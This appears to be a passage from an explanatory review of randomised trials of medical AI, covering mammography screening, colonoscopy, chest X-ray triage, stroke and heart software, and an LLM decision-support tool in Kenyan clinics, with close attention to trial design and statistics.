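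The next round of screening could help to show whether the extra cancers were dangerous ones found early. If they were, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round. *AI for reading screening mammograms*, published in 2020 before MASAI began, argued that trials should cover at least two rounds and the two years after them, and should count large or advanced cancers instead of all cancers. Comparing the groups in the next round works only if the control group continues with double reading, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI. If the control group were screened with AI too, software that finds harmless cancers would find them in that group as well, and the totals would even out whether or not there had been overdiagnosis.

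### One region, one product and no count of deaths

All the mammograms came from one make of machine and went to one reading unit, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the trial tested only one program. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a reaction to the final results, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists these as limits on how widely the result applies. Wendie Berg, one of three American radiologists whom Hall interviewed, answered the concern about a single region by saying that researchers have widely validated Transpara in diverse populations and on different equipment. That is evidence about the software's accuracy, but MASAI's result also depended on how the radiologists responded to the software.

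The program has changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that installs version 2.1 would probably send more cancers to two radiologists, but might not have fewer interval cancers.

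How the control group's mammograms are read also matters. In this part of Sweden the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, whereas in Norway the two read independently, which might catch more cancers and so be harder to match. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens ved mammografi* (2025), in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, notes that the two countries also differ in the women screened, the time between screens and how often radiologists recall women.

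In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so MASAI's procedure would save no readings and would add a second one for the 7% of women with a score of 10. AI might still help an American radiologist find more cancers, but the trial cannot show this because it had no group whose mammograms were read by a single radiologist without AI.

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and a higher detection rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Lång and colleagues point out that screening with tomosynthesis finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* simulates screening in American women aged 40 to 74 to estimate deaths. Such estimates rely on assumptions about the extent to which earlier detection prolongs life.

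The uncertainty also makes it unclear whether AI is cost-effective. In a Norwegian cost model summarised by cancer.fr (2025), AI was cost-effective if it reduced interval cancers by at least 5% or added only €1 to the cost of each examination. MASAI's confidence interval includes both no reduction and reductions greater than 5%. In the model, cutting screen reading by 30% to 50% would free an estimated 3% to 4% of breast centre radiologists' total working time.

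### ScreenTrustMRI

Reading mammograms more accurately cannot reveal tumours that do not show on them. MRI finds more cancers but takes too many resources to offer to everyone, as Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, led from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and published in the *Lancet* in November 2026, used AI to identify women who might benefit from an MRI scan.

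*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which a program called AISmartDensity estimated breast cancer risk from mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. The researchers then compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 women the program had identified as high risk. Their main measure was early detection failure, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it.

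Offering MRI avoided one failure for about every 47 women. If the groups were similar in size, the rates correspond to about three failures with MRI and 17 without. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with so few cases its true size could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. This measure has an advantage over a count of detected cancers because finding many small, harmless tumours does not improve it, but it also leaves out the harm of finding them.

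The trial tested AI selection followed by MRI. Every woman had a high AI score, and only the MRI differed between the groups. The result therefore shows that MRI reduces failures among women the software selects. It does not show that the software selects women better than another method would, because no group was chosen in any other way.

Indirect evidence suggests that how women were selected for MRI mattered. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that offered it only to women with extremely dense breasts. However, the trials were in different screening programmes, so their populations and screening intervals may explain part of the gap. A direct test would randomly assign women to selection by AI or by breast density and offer MRI to the same number in each group.

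### Trials in Norway, Britain and the United States

A Norwegian trial, AIMS, may show whether radiologists need to see the software's output for it to help. Its two parts both use Transpara and compare AI-supported reading with independent double reading. According to *AIMS Norway*, from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI), AIMS 1 began recruiting in November 2024, with a target of about 140,000 women. One radiologist reads the low-risk examinations and two read the rest. Radiologists see the AI results only if a suspicious finding leads to a meeting to decide on recall. In AIMS 2, planned for about 40,000 women, radiologists see the results from the start, and only high-risk examinations are read by two radiologists, as in MASAI.

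If many more cancers are detected in the AI group than in the control group in AIMS 2 but not in AIMS 1, the scores and marks are probably responsible. The comparison will be rough because the two parts run in different regions and sort the examinations differently. At Swedish detection rates, each group in AIMS 2 would have only about 100 screen-detected cancers. In AIMS 1, the software also scores the control group's mammograms, but nobody sees those scores until data collection ends. Researchers can then check how many of the cancers that double reading missed had received a high score.

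Britain's trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), has begun recruiting (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. When the government announced the trial in February 2025, it said the software could let one specialist do screening work that now takes two.

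EDITH's size could make it much more informative than MASAI about interval cancers. If the women were split equally between the two groups and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, the trial could estimate the ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups to within about ±11%, compared with about ±30% in MASAI. England screens women every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear and should make the estimate more precise. Faster reading alone would not solve the staffing problem. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

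The American PRISM trial tests AI in single reading, which MASAI did not cover. It randomly assigns each mammogram to a radiologist working alone or to a radiologist with AI. American radiologists recall far more women than Swedish ones do. PRISM is designed to show whether AI can lower recall or find more cancers when only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Both are aims listed in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Milch and Lee, 2025).

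## Randomised trials in endoscopy, chest imaging, stroke and heart disease

Most randomised trials of medical AI are far smaller than MASAI. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023 in which software influenced the care of real patients. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 (43%), radiology for 11 and cardiology for five. The median number of patients analysed was 359, and 54 of the 86 trials were single-centre.

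Of the 86 trials, 70 (81%) reported a favourable result on their primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. The software brought a significant improvement in 65 of these and was non-inferior in five. In 46 trials, the primary endpoint was a measure of diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of patients in whom a doctor finds a polyp. Software that points out polyps affects that share directly, but patients benefit only if the extra finding leads to treatment, the treatment works, and the disease would otherwise have harmed them.

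Researchers choose process measures partly because trials that use them can need far fewer patients. A trial with about 320 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a detection rate from 30% to 45%. It would need about 24,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 4.3% to 3.6%.

Han and colleagues also consider publication bias likely. Companies had developed 47 of the 86 systems. Eight of the 16 trials that failed on their primary endpoint reported a significant improvement on a secondary one. These improvements are weak evidence, because a trial with five independent secondary measures and no real effect has a 23% chance of at least one significant result.

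AI improved detection more consistently than it saved time. Of the 52 trials that measured the time taken, 18 found that work was significantly faster with AI and 13 found that it was significantly slower. AI saved time in all five radiology trials that measured it, and most of the trials where work took longer were in gastroenterology.

### Polyp detection during colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. The endoscopist decides whether each marked area is a polyp and usually removes any polyp at once, and a pathologist later determines its type. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

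Removing polyps during one examination changes what a second can find, so researchers cannot simply examine the same patients with and without the software. Han and colleagues see this as a reason why gastroenterology has so many randomised trials. All 37 of these trials tested software that analysed video to assist a clinician, and 36 had a primary endpoint such as a detection rate or a miss rate. Results were favourable in 29, so the evidence that such software helps endoscopists find more is fairly consistent.

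Just four groups ran 24 of the 37 trials: Wuhan University and the companies Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm. Endoscopists can also see the software's boxes on their screens, so they cannot be blinded, and some may search harder because they know the trial is testing the software.

A higher detection rate does not necessarily mean fewer cancers. Most adenomas never become cancer, and small ones are the least likely to. Endoscopists already find most large polyps unaided, so the additional polyps found with the software will tend to be small. The detection rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one.

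Suppose that software raises the number of people with a detected adenoma by 70 in every 1,000. If each extra adenoma had a 5% chance of becoming cancer before the next colonoscopy, removing them would prevent one cancer for about every 290 people examined. If the chance were 0.5%, preventing one cancer would require examining about 2,900 people, even though the detection rate would be the same. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, software did not help experienced endoscopists find more polyps of at least 5 mm.

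The drawbacks are easier to see. Each polyp removal carries a small risk of bleeding and gives the pathologist another sample to examine. Doctors also often call patients with adenomas back sooner for another colonoscopy. Of the 32 gastroenterology trials that measured time, 12 found longer procedures with AI and two found shorter ones. Doctors who use the software may also become less skilled at examinations without it.

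Measuring the effect on cancer directly would take a very large trial. If 1% of people developed bowel cancer within ten years of a colonoscopy and the software prevented a tenth of those cases, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Moving abnormal chest X-rays up the queue

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether faster reading leads to faster diagnosis. In England, a general practitioner (GP) who suspects a chest problem usually orders an X-ray, which waits in a queue for a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, five National Health Service (NHS) trusts took part between July 2023 and December 2024, using the commercial program qXR. The program analysed X-rays throughout the trial but moved abnormal ones forward for immediate review only on randomly chosen days.

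Woznitza, Smith and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They analysed 93,326 X-rays and found 558 people with lung cancer. The table gives median times. The time to a radiologist's report comes from *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, a statement from the trial team's research centre, NIHR UCLH BRC.

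| | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Radiologists reported 13 hours sooner, but none of the later steps was significantly faster. Cancers were at a similar stage in the two groups. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting," and pointed to later steps such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that quickly.

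The 53-day figure overstates how long a patient with a suspicious X-ray waits, because it covers all 13,347 CT scans done after an X-ray. Most of these were done weeks or months later, and many were probably for other reasons. Among patients sent for an urgent scan because of suspected cancer, the median wait was six days with priority and seven without. Even for these patients, 13 hours is a small part of the wait.

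The trial estimated the time to CT more precisely than the time to cancer diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the time to CT runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer, so a useful effect is unlikely. The interval for the time to diagnosis, based on only 558 cancers, runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly eight days faster to seven days slower. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays from primary care.

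AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results from a 2024 radiology conference, shortly before the trial ended. These results seemed more promising than the final analysis, which did not confirm the benefit in the headline.

LungIMPACT ran the software in both groups and tested only the order of reading, so it cannot show whether radiologists find more cancers with AI than without it. The software's result differed from the radiologist's report on 28,261 X-rays (30%), and experts who reviewed the disagreements found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. In 53 of the 558 people with cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist did not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both marked the X-ray as abnormal.

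Some of those 53 people might have had an earlier diagnosis if someone had acted on the software's finding. But the comparison of 106 days with 38 is not randomised. Cancers that a radiologist overlooks are probably fainter, and a doctor who had looked again might still have seen nothing. The trial team suggests that a confirmed AI finding should trigger the next tests automatically, and a further trial could compare this approach with current practice.

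### Alerts for blocked brain arteries

Time matters more in a stroke caused by a blocked large artery in the brain, because brain tissue dies while the blockage lasts. Doctors can remove the clot with a thin tube inserted into an artery. Alert software examines the CT scan of the arteries as soon as it is taken and notifies the treatment team by phone if it detects a blockage, so the team can start assembling before a radiologist has reported on the scan.

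Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed randomised trials in heart disease and stroke, including an American trial of AI software with 243 patients. In this stepped-wedge trial, every hospital started without the software, and they switched to it one after another in random order. The time from hospital arrival to groin puncture was 11.2 minutes shorter with the software (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Because more of the patients treated with the software come from the later months, the analysis has to separate its effect from any general improvement over the same period.

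The 11-minute saving is a process measure, and 243 patients are too few to show how it affects recovery. If the saving raised the share of patients who regain their independence from 45% to 48%, a trial would need about 8,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In a trial of 43,234 patients in Taiwan, software that recognised the typical heart-attack pattern on an electrocardiogram shortened the time from arrival to the opening of the blocked artery by 14 minutes.

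A much larger stroke trial in China measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals to use or not use a decision support system for stroke, and followed 21,603 patients for three months. The combined rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease was 26% lower in hospitals with the system (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The software supported clinicians' decisions about care for patients who had already had a stroke, so the trial provides no evidence on whether alerts for blocked arteries improve outcomes.

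### What the pooled heart trials show

Ong and colleagues found 31 randomised trials with 1,685,717 patients in a search updated in April 2026. Of these, 17 had appeared since the start of 2024, so the field has grown quickly since Han and colleagues' count. The primary endpoint significantly favoured AI in 22 trials (71%). Only seven trials had a low risk of bias, and two thirds of the 31 followed patients for less than a year.

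Most primary endpoints were again process measures or other intermediate results, such as a new diagnosis, a blood pressure reading or the time an examination takes. Three trials used what the reviewers call hard clinical endpoints, and the results favoured AI in all three. One was the Chinese stroke trial. Another found that an irregular heart rhythm returned less often when AI guided the procedure to correct it. The third, which measured deaths, is described below. This is encouraging, but trials with positive results are also the most likely to be published.

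The number of patients is a misleading measure of the evidence, because 1,553,175 of them (92%) came from one trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice. These were all the patients registered at the participating practices, and very few were examined with the device.

In a pooled analysis of three trials of decision support based on medical images, 3.2% of patients with AI had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or death, compared with 4.3% of patients without it. The risk ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96), or 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients. But the Chinese stroke trial supplied about 93% of these patients. The other two trials, with 455 and 1,216 patients, tested software that estimates from a CT scan how far a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow. The pooled ratio therefore mostly reflects the stroke trial and gives little information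 about imaging software for heart disease.

Ong and colleagues warn that leaving out any one of the three trials makes the result non-significant. This is partly because their statistical method widens the confidence interval when there are few trials. It multiplies the standard error by 4.3 with three trials and 12.7 with two, compared with 1.96 in a single large sample. Dropping one of the small trials would hardly change the estimate, but this method almost never gives a significant result with two trials. The more serious weakness is that the result depends on a single trial. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for this outcome and low or very low for all the others.

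Apps that use AI to help people manage high blood pressure lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 3.2 mm Hg across three small trials, but the certainty of this evidence was low. In four trials of software that analyses heart recordings, the risk ratio for new heart failure diagnoses was 1.22 (confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14). Results differed widely between these trials, and the stethoscope trial was the outlier. Without it, the ratio was 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85).

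### Two heart-trace trials and a stethoscope

Three of the larger trials differ in ways that help to explain this disagreement. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) tested software that checks an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weak heart. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and the trial counted 50% or less as low. This trial, also known as EAGLE, is unrelated to the lung cancer system of that name. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used ECGs to predict which hospital patients were likely to die. The British stethoscope trial, TRICORDER, reported its final results in 2026.

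| | ECG, weak heart | ECG, risk of death | AI stethoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Taiwan | United Kingdom |
| Patients | 22,641 | 15,965 | 1.55 million registered |
| Units randomised | 120 primary care teams | Individual patients | 205 general practices |
| Main measure | New diagnosis of low ejection fraction in 90 days | Death within 90 days | New diagnosis of heart failure in 12 months |
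| With AI | 2.1% | 3.6% | 0.19% |
| Without AI | 1.6% | 4.3% | 0.23% |
| Published ratio | 1.32 (odds) | 0.83 (hazard) | 0.94 (rate) |

In the American trial, the software found a likely weak heart, meaning a low ejection fraction, in 6% of patients. Among them, doctors with access to the result ordered an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that confirms the diagnosis, for 49.6%, compared with 38.1% in the control group. They diagnosed low ejection fraction in 19.5%, compared with 14.5%. The 11.5 extra scans per 100 patients led to 5 extra diagnoses, a yield of 43%. The yield in the control group was 38%, so the extra scans were about as productive as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway. Across all patients, the number of scans differed little between the groups.

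Tsai and colleagues tested the same idea in 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. New diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 30 days rose by half, but *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports no significant difference in deaths (4.3% with the software and 4.5% without it; hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, notes that neither this trial nor the American one was designed to show a benefit to patients. Thirty days is also a short time for treatment of a weak heart to save lives.

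### Fewer deaths after an alert

Lin and colleagues measured deaths directly. The software warned the doctor when a patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 10% crossed the threshold. Deaths from any cause within 90 days fell from 4.3% to 3.6%, or one fewer for about every 140 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true relative reduction could be from 1% to 30%.

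Death from any cause is a strong measure because doctors who know a patient's group cannot easily misjudge it. The reduction in deaths was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the alerts caused it, and those patients also received more intensive care. Because the trial randomised individual patients, the same 39 doctors treated both groups. If the alerts made them more watchful in general, the trial would have underestimated the effect.

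There are other reasons for caution. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the AI group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. With about 800 high-risk patients in each group, that is around two deaths against 19, a reduction of more than 90%. Few treatments achieve that, so chance has probably exaggerated the effect. Lin and colleagues say it is not fully clear how the alerts reduced deaths. According to the paper's declaration of interests, the software's developers have licensed it to a computer company, and many of the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. The best test would be for an independent team to repeat the trial in another country.

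### The AI stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

The stethoscope in the British trial is about the size of a playing card. A clinician holds it against a patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sound and electrical activity, and algorithms check the recording for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients received stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients continued as usual.

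Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the first group and 1,984 in the second. The ratio of the raw rates is 0.82, but the published ratio is 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), presumably because it is adjusted for differences between the practices. The stethoscope is therefore unlikely to have increased diagnoses by more than about 2%. It was also supposed to lead to earlier detection, but the balance between diagnoses made in the community and in hospital did not differ between the groups.

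These figures come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were randomised, whether or not anyone used the device. The result most people had heard came from a per-protocol analysis, which the researchers presented in August 2025. It compared patients examined using the stethoscope with similar patients at the control practices. The British Heart Foundation, one of the trial's funders, announced in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that the examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation.

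In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the statistician Thomas Lumley points out that the trial had already finished when the first results appeared, and only the analysis changed. The per-protocol figures are not randomised evidence, because doctors chose whom to examine. The researchers could link records for only about half of the examined patients. A commenter there notes that examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which make heart disease more likely. Statistical matching can correct for recorded differences, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion that something was wrong.

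Doctors used the stethoscopes on only 12,725 patients, about 1.8% of those registered at the practices that had the device. The British Heart Foundation reports that after 12 months, 70% of these practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that nearly 40% had stopped altogether by then, and that five practices had made 34% of all the recordings. The device did not connect to the electronic patient record, so clinicians had to enter the results by hand.

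Low use would explain why the trial missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the per-protocol analysis suggests. At the control practices' rate, the practices with stethoscopes would have expected about 1,640 new cases of heart failure. If the examined patients had only average risk, they would have accounted for 30 of those cases, and detecting 2.33 times as many would add about 40 cases, or 2.4%. The trial could easily have missed that. But the device was meant for people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs. If their risk was five times the average, the same effect would add nearly 200 cases, or 12%, well above the upper limit of 2%. The stethoscope may well detect some heart failure that doctors would miss, but unless the examined patients were at little more than average risk, some of the 2.33-fold difference must come from which patients doctors chose to examine.

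A blood test or scan showed that two thirds of the people the software flagged for heart failure did not have it.

Doctors in the American ECG trial had much less to do. The software automatically analysed ECGs they had already ordered for ordinary reasons. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered an email to the clinician and a report in the patient's record, and further emails followed if the clinician neither ordered a scan nor explained why not. Under the protocol of the British trial, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, clinicians used the device at their own discretion.

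This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two results, though the trials also differed in country, patients and software. Automatic delivery has limits. Even with reminders, half of the American patients with a positive result did not have the recommended scan within the trial. In another American trial, included by Ong and colleagues, software searched electronic records for patients with atrial fibrillation who might need drugs to prevent a stroke, but doctors prescribed no more of these drugs than before.

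## Trials of decision support in consultations and hospital wards

The heart-trace software in the American trial used a test that doctors had already ordered. Many decision support systems use only what is already in the patient's record, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and notes. A practice can run such a system on every patient at little cost, but any benefit depends on what clinicians do with the output during a consultation or ward round.

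### Risk models in primary care

Jain and colleagues searched for studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which primary care clinicians used decision support with real patients. Of the 24 they found, 14 tested fixed rules or equations. The other ten, six of them randomised trials, tested systems that had learned from data. None of these systems was an LLM.

One trial, with 5,325 patients at American health centres, tested a model that searched records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. Clinicians newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients with the model and 12.4% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.11). The rate was 15.4% in a third group, which had both the model and a patient questionnaire. No group had the questionnaire alone, so the model may not have contributed to that increase.

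In another trial, clinicians received a prompt when a model flagged a patient who might need drugs to prevent HIV infection. Slightly more patients started this care with the prompts (6% against 4.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The prompts seemed to work better with clinicians who already treated people with HIV and so knew how to respond.

Only two of the ten studies measured patient outcomes, and neither demonstrated a benefit. In a trial of 184 children with asthma, 12% had an attack with the software and 15% without it. The odds ratio was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.37 to 1.96), so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. A trial would need about 4,000 children to detect a fall from 15% to 12% reliably. Clinicians in the trial estimated that reviewing a record took 3.5 minutes with the software and 11.3 minutes without it, but the reviews were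 not timed.

The other trial gave physiotherapists software that based its advice on a library of earlier patients with muscle and joint pain. Among 724 adults, 55.4% felt better after 12 weeks with the software and 54.8% without it. On one measure of daily function, 59.7% improved with the software and 70.3% without it. The physiotherapists used the software little, and mainly to confirm what they already did, so it is unclear how its advice could have caused this worse result.

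The ten studies rarely measured the harms expected from these systems, such as false alarms, overdiagnosis and false reassurance. Jain and colleagues rated the evidence on patient outcomes as low-certainty.

### Trials in intensive care

Deaths are common in intensive care, so a trial there needs far fewer patients to detect a change in the death rate. For example, about 12,000 patients would give a trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 18%.

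*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total, five of AI and five of conventional computerised support. Eight of the ten improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was deteriorating or how closely they followed a protocol. Two reported fewer deaths, one using a model that predicts sepsis and the other a machine-learning early-warning system.

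If none of the systems had any effect, two or more of ten trials would show a significant reduction in deaths by chance only about 2% of the time. That is some evidence of a real benefit, and it is stronger than observational studies of sepsis alerts can provide. But publication bias may play a part here too, and most of the ten trials found no consistent effect on patients. Reports often omitted the software version, its training data and how clinicians responded to it. Without those details, a hospital cannot tell whether the product it is considering is the one that worked.

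### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most closely studied LLM tool in routine consultations is AI Consult, which Penda Health developed with its record-system supplier. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine.

The tool runs in the background. Each time the clinician completes part of the electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

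From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

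The team reported the tool's relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. These two figures imply the approximate error rates below, which cover the main study period from March.

| Part of the visit | Records with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
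| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This random disagreement tends to make differences between groups harder to detect, so it does not cast doubt on the improvement in the records.

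Access to the tool was not enough by itself. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could see how often each group finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to encourage its use, and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month, before most of this coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and not statistically significant.

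Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The Kenyan randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, an independently funded trial of the same tool began at all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and family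 physicians then judged each reported event. Neither group knew which clinicians had been assigned the tool.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was higher with it.

The likely reason is that the trial randomised clinicians, and the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without. If patients at some clinics were sicker or more likely to return, the raw comparison would wrongly attribute differences between the clinics to the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse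 the result.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

In this example, the tool reduces failures at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline, so it mainly compares clinicians working in the same place. This is the right way to analyse such a trial, so the adjusted result deserves more weight than the raw one.

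The result is still imprecise. The trial recorded 196 failures, about six per clinic in each group, which is very little information for estimating a separate baseline for each of the 16 clinics. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. The confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial did not establish whether the tool reduces failures.

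### What a 2% failure rate does to a trial

When 98% of patients recover without treatment failure, few are left for a better decision to help. The number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ is approximately

patients = 2 × 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for significance and power. The 1.5 is the design effect, which Agweyu and colleagues include because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With this design effect, 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 unrelated ones.

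| Fall in the failure rate | Relative reduction | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 50% | about 7,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 25% | about 32,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 13% | about 130,000 |

The team planned the trial around the first row and aimed for 9,000 patients to allow for losses. The last row assumes that failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors in the earlier study, a difference that no trial of this size could have detected. Only 31 patients in the analysis went to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without. The team estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths.

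### Better notes, similar outcomes

Six Kenyan family physicians who assessed 2,000 consultations in the trial also preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

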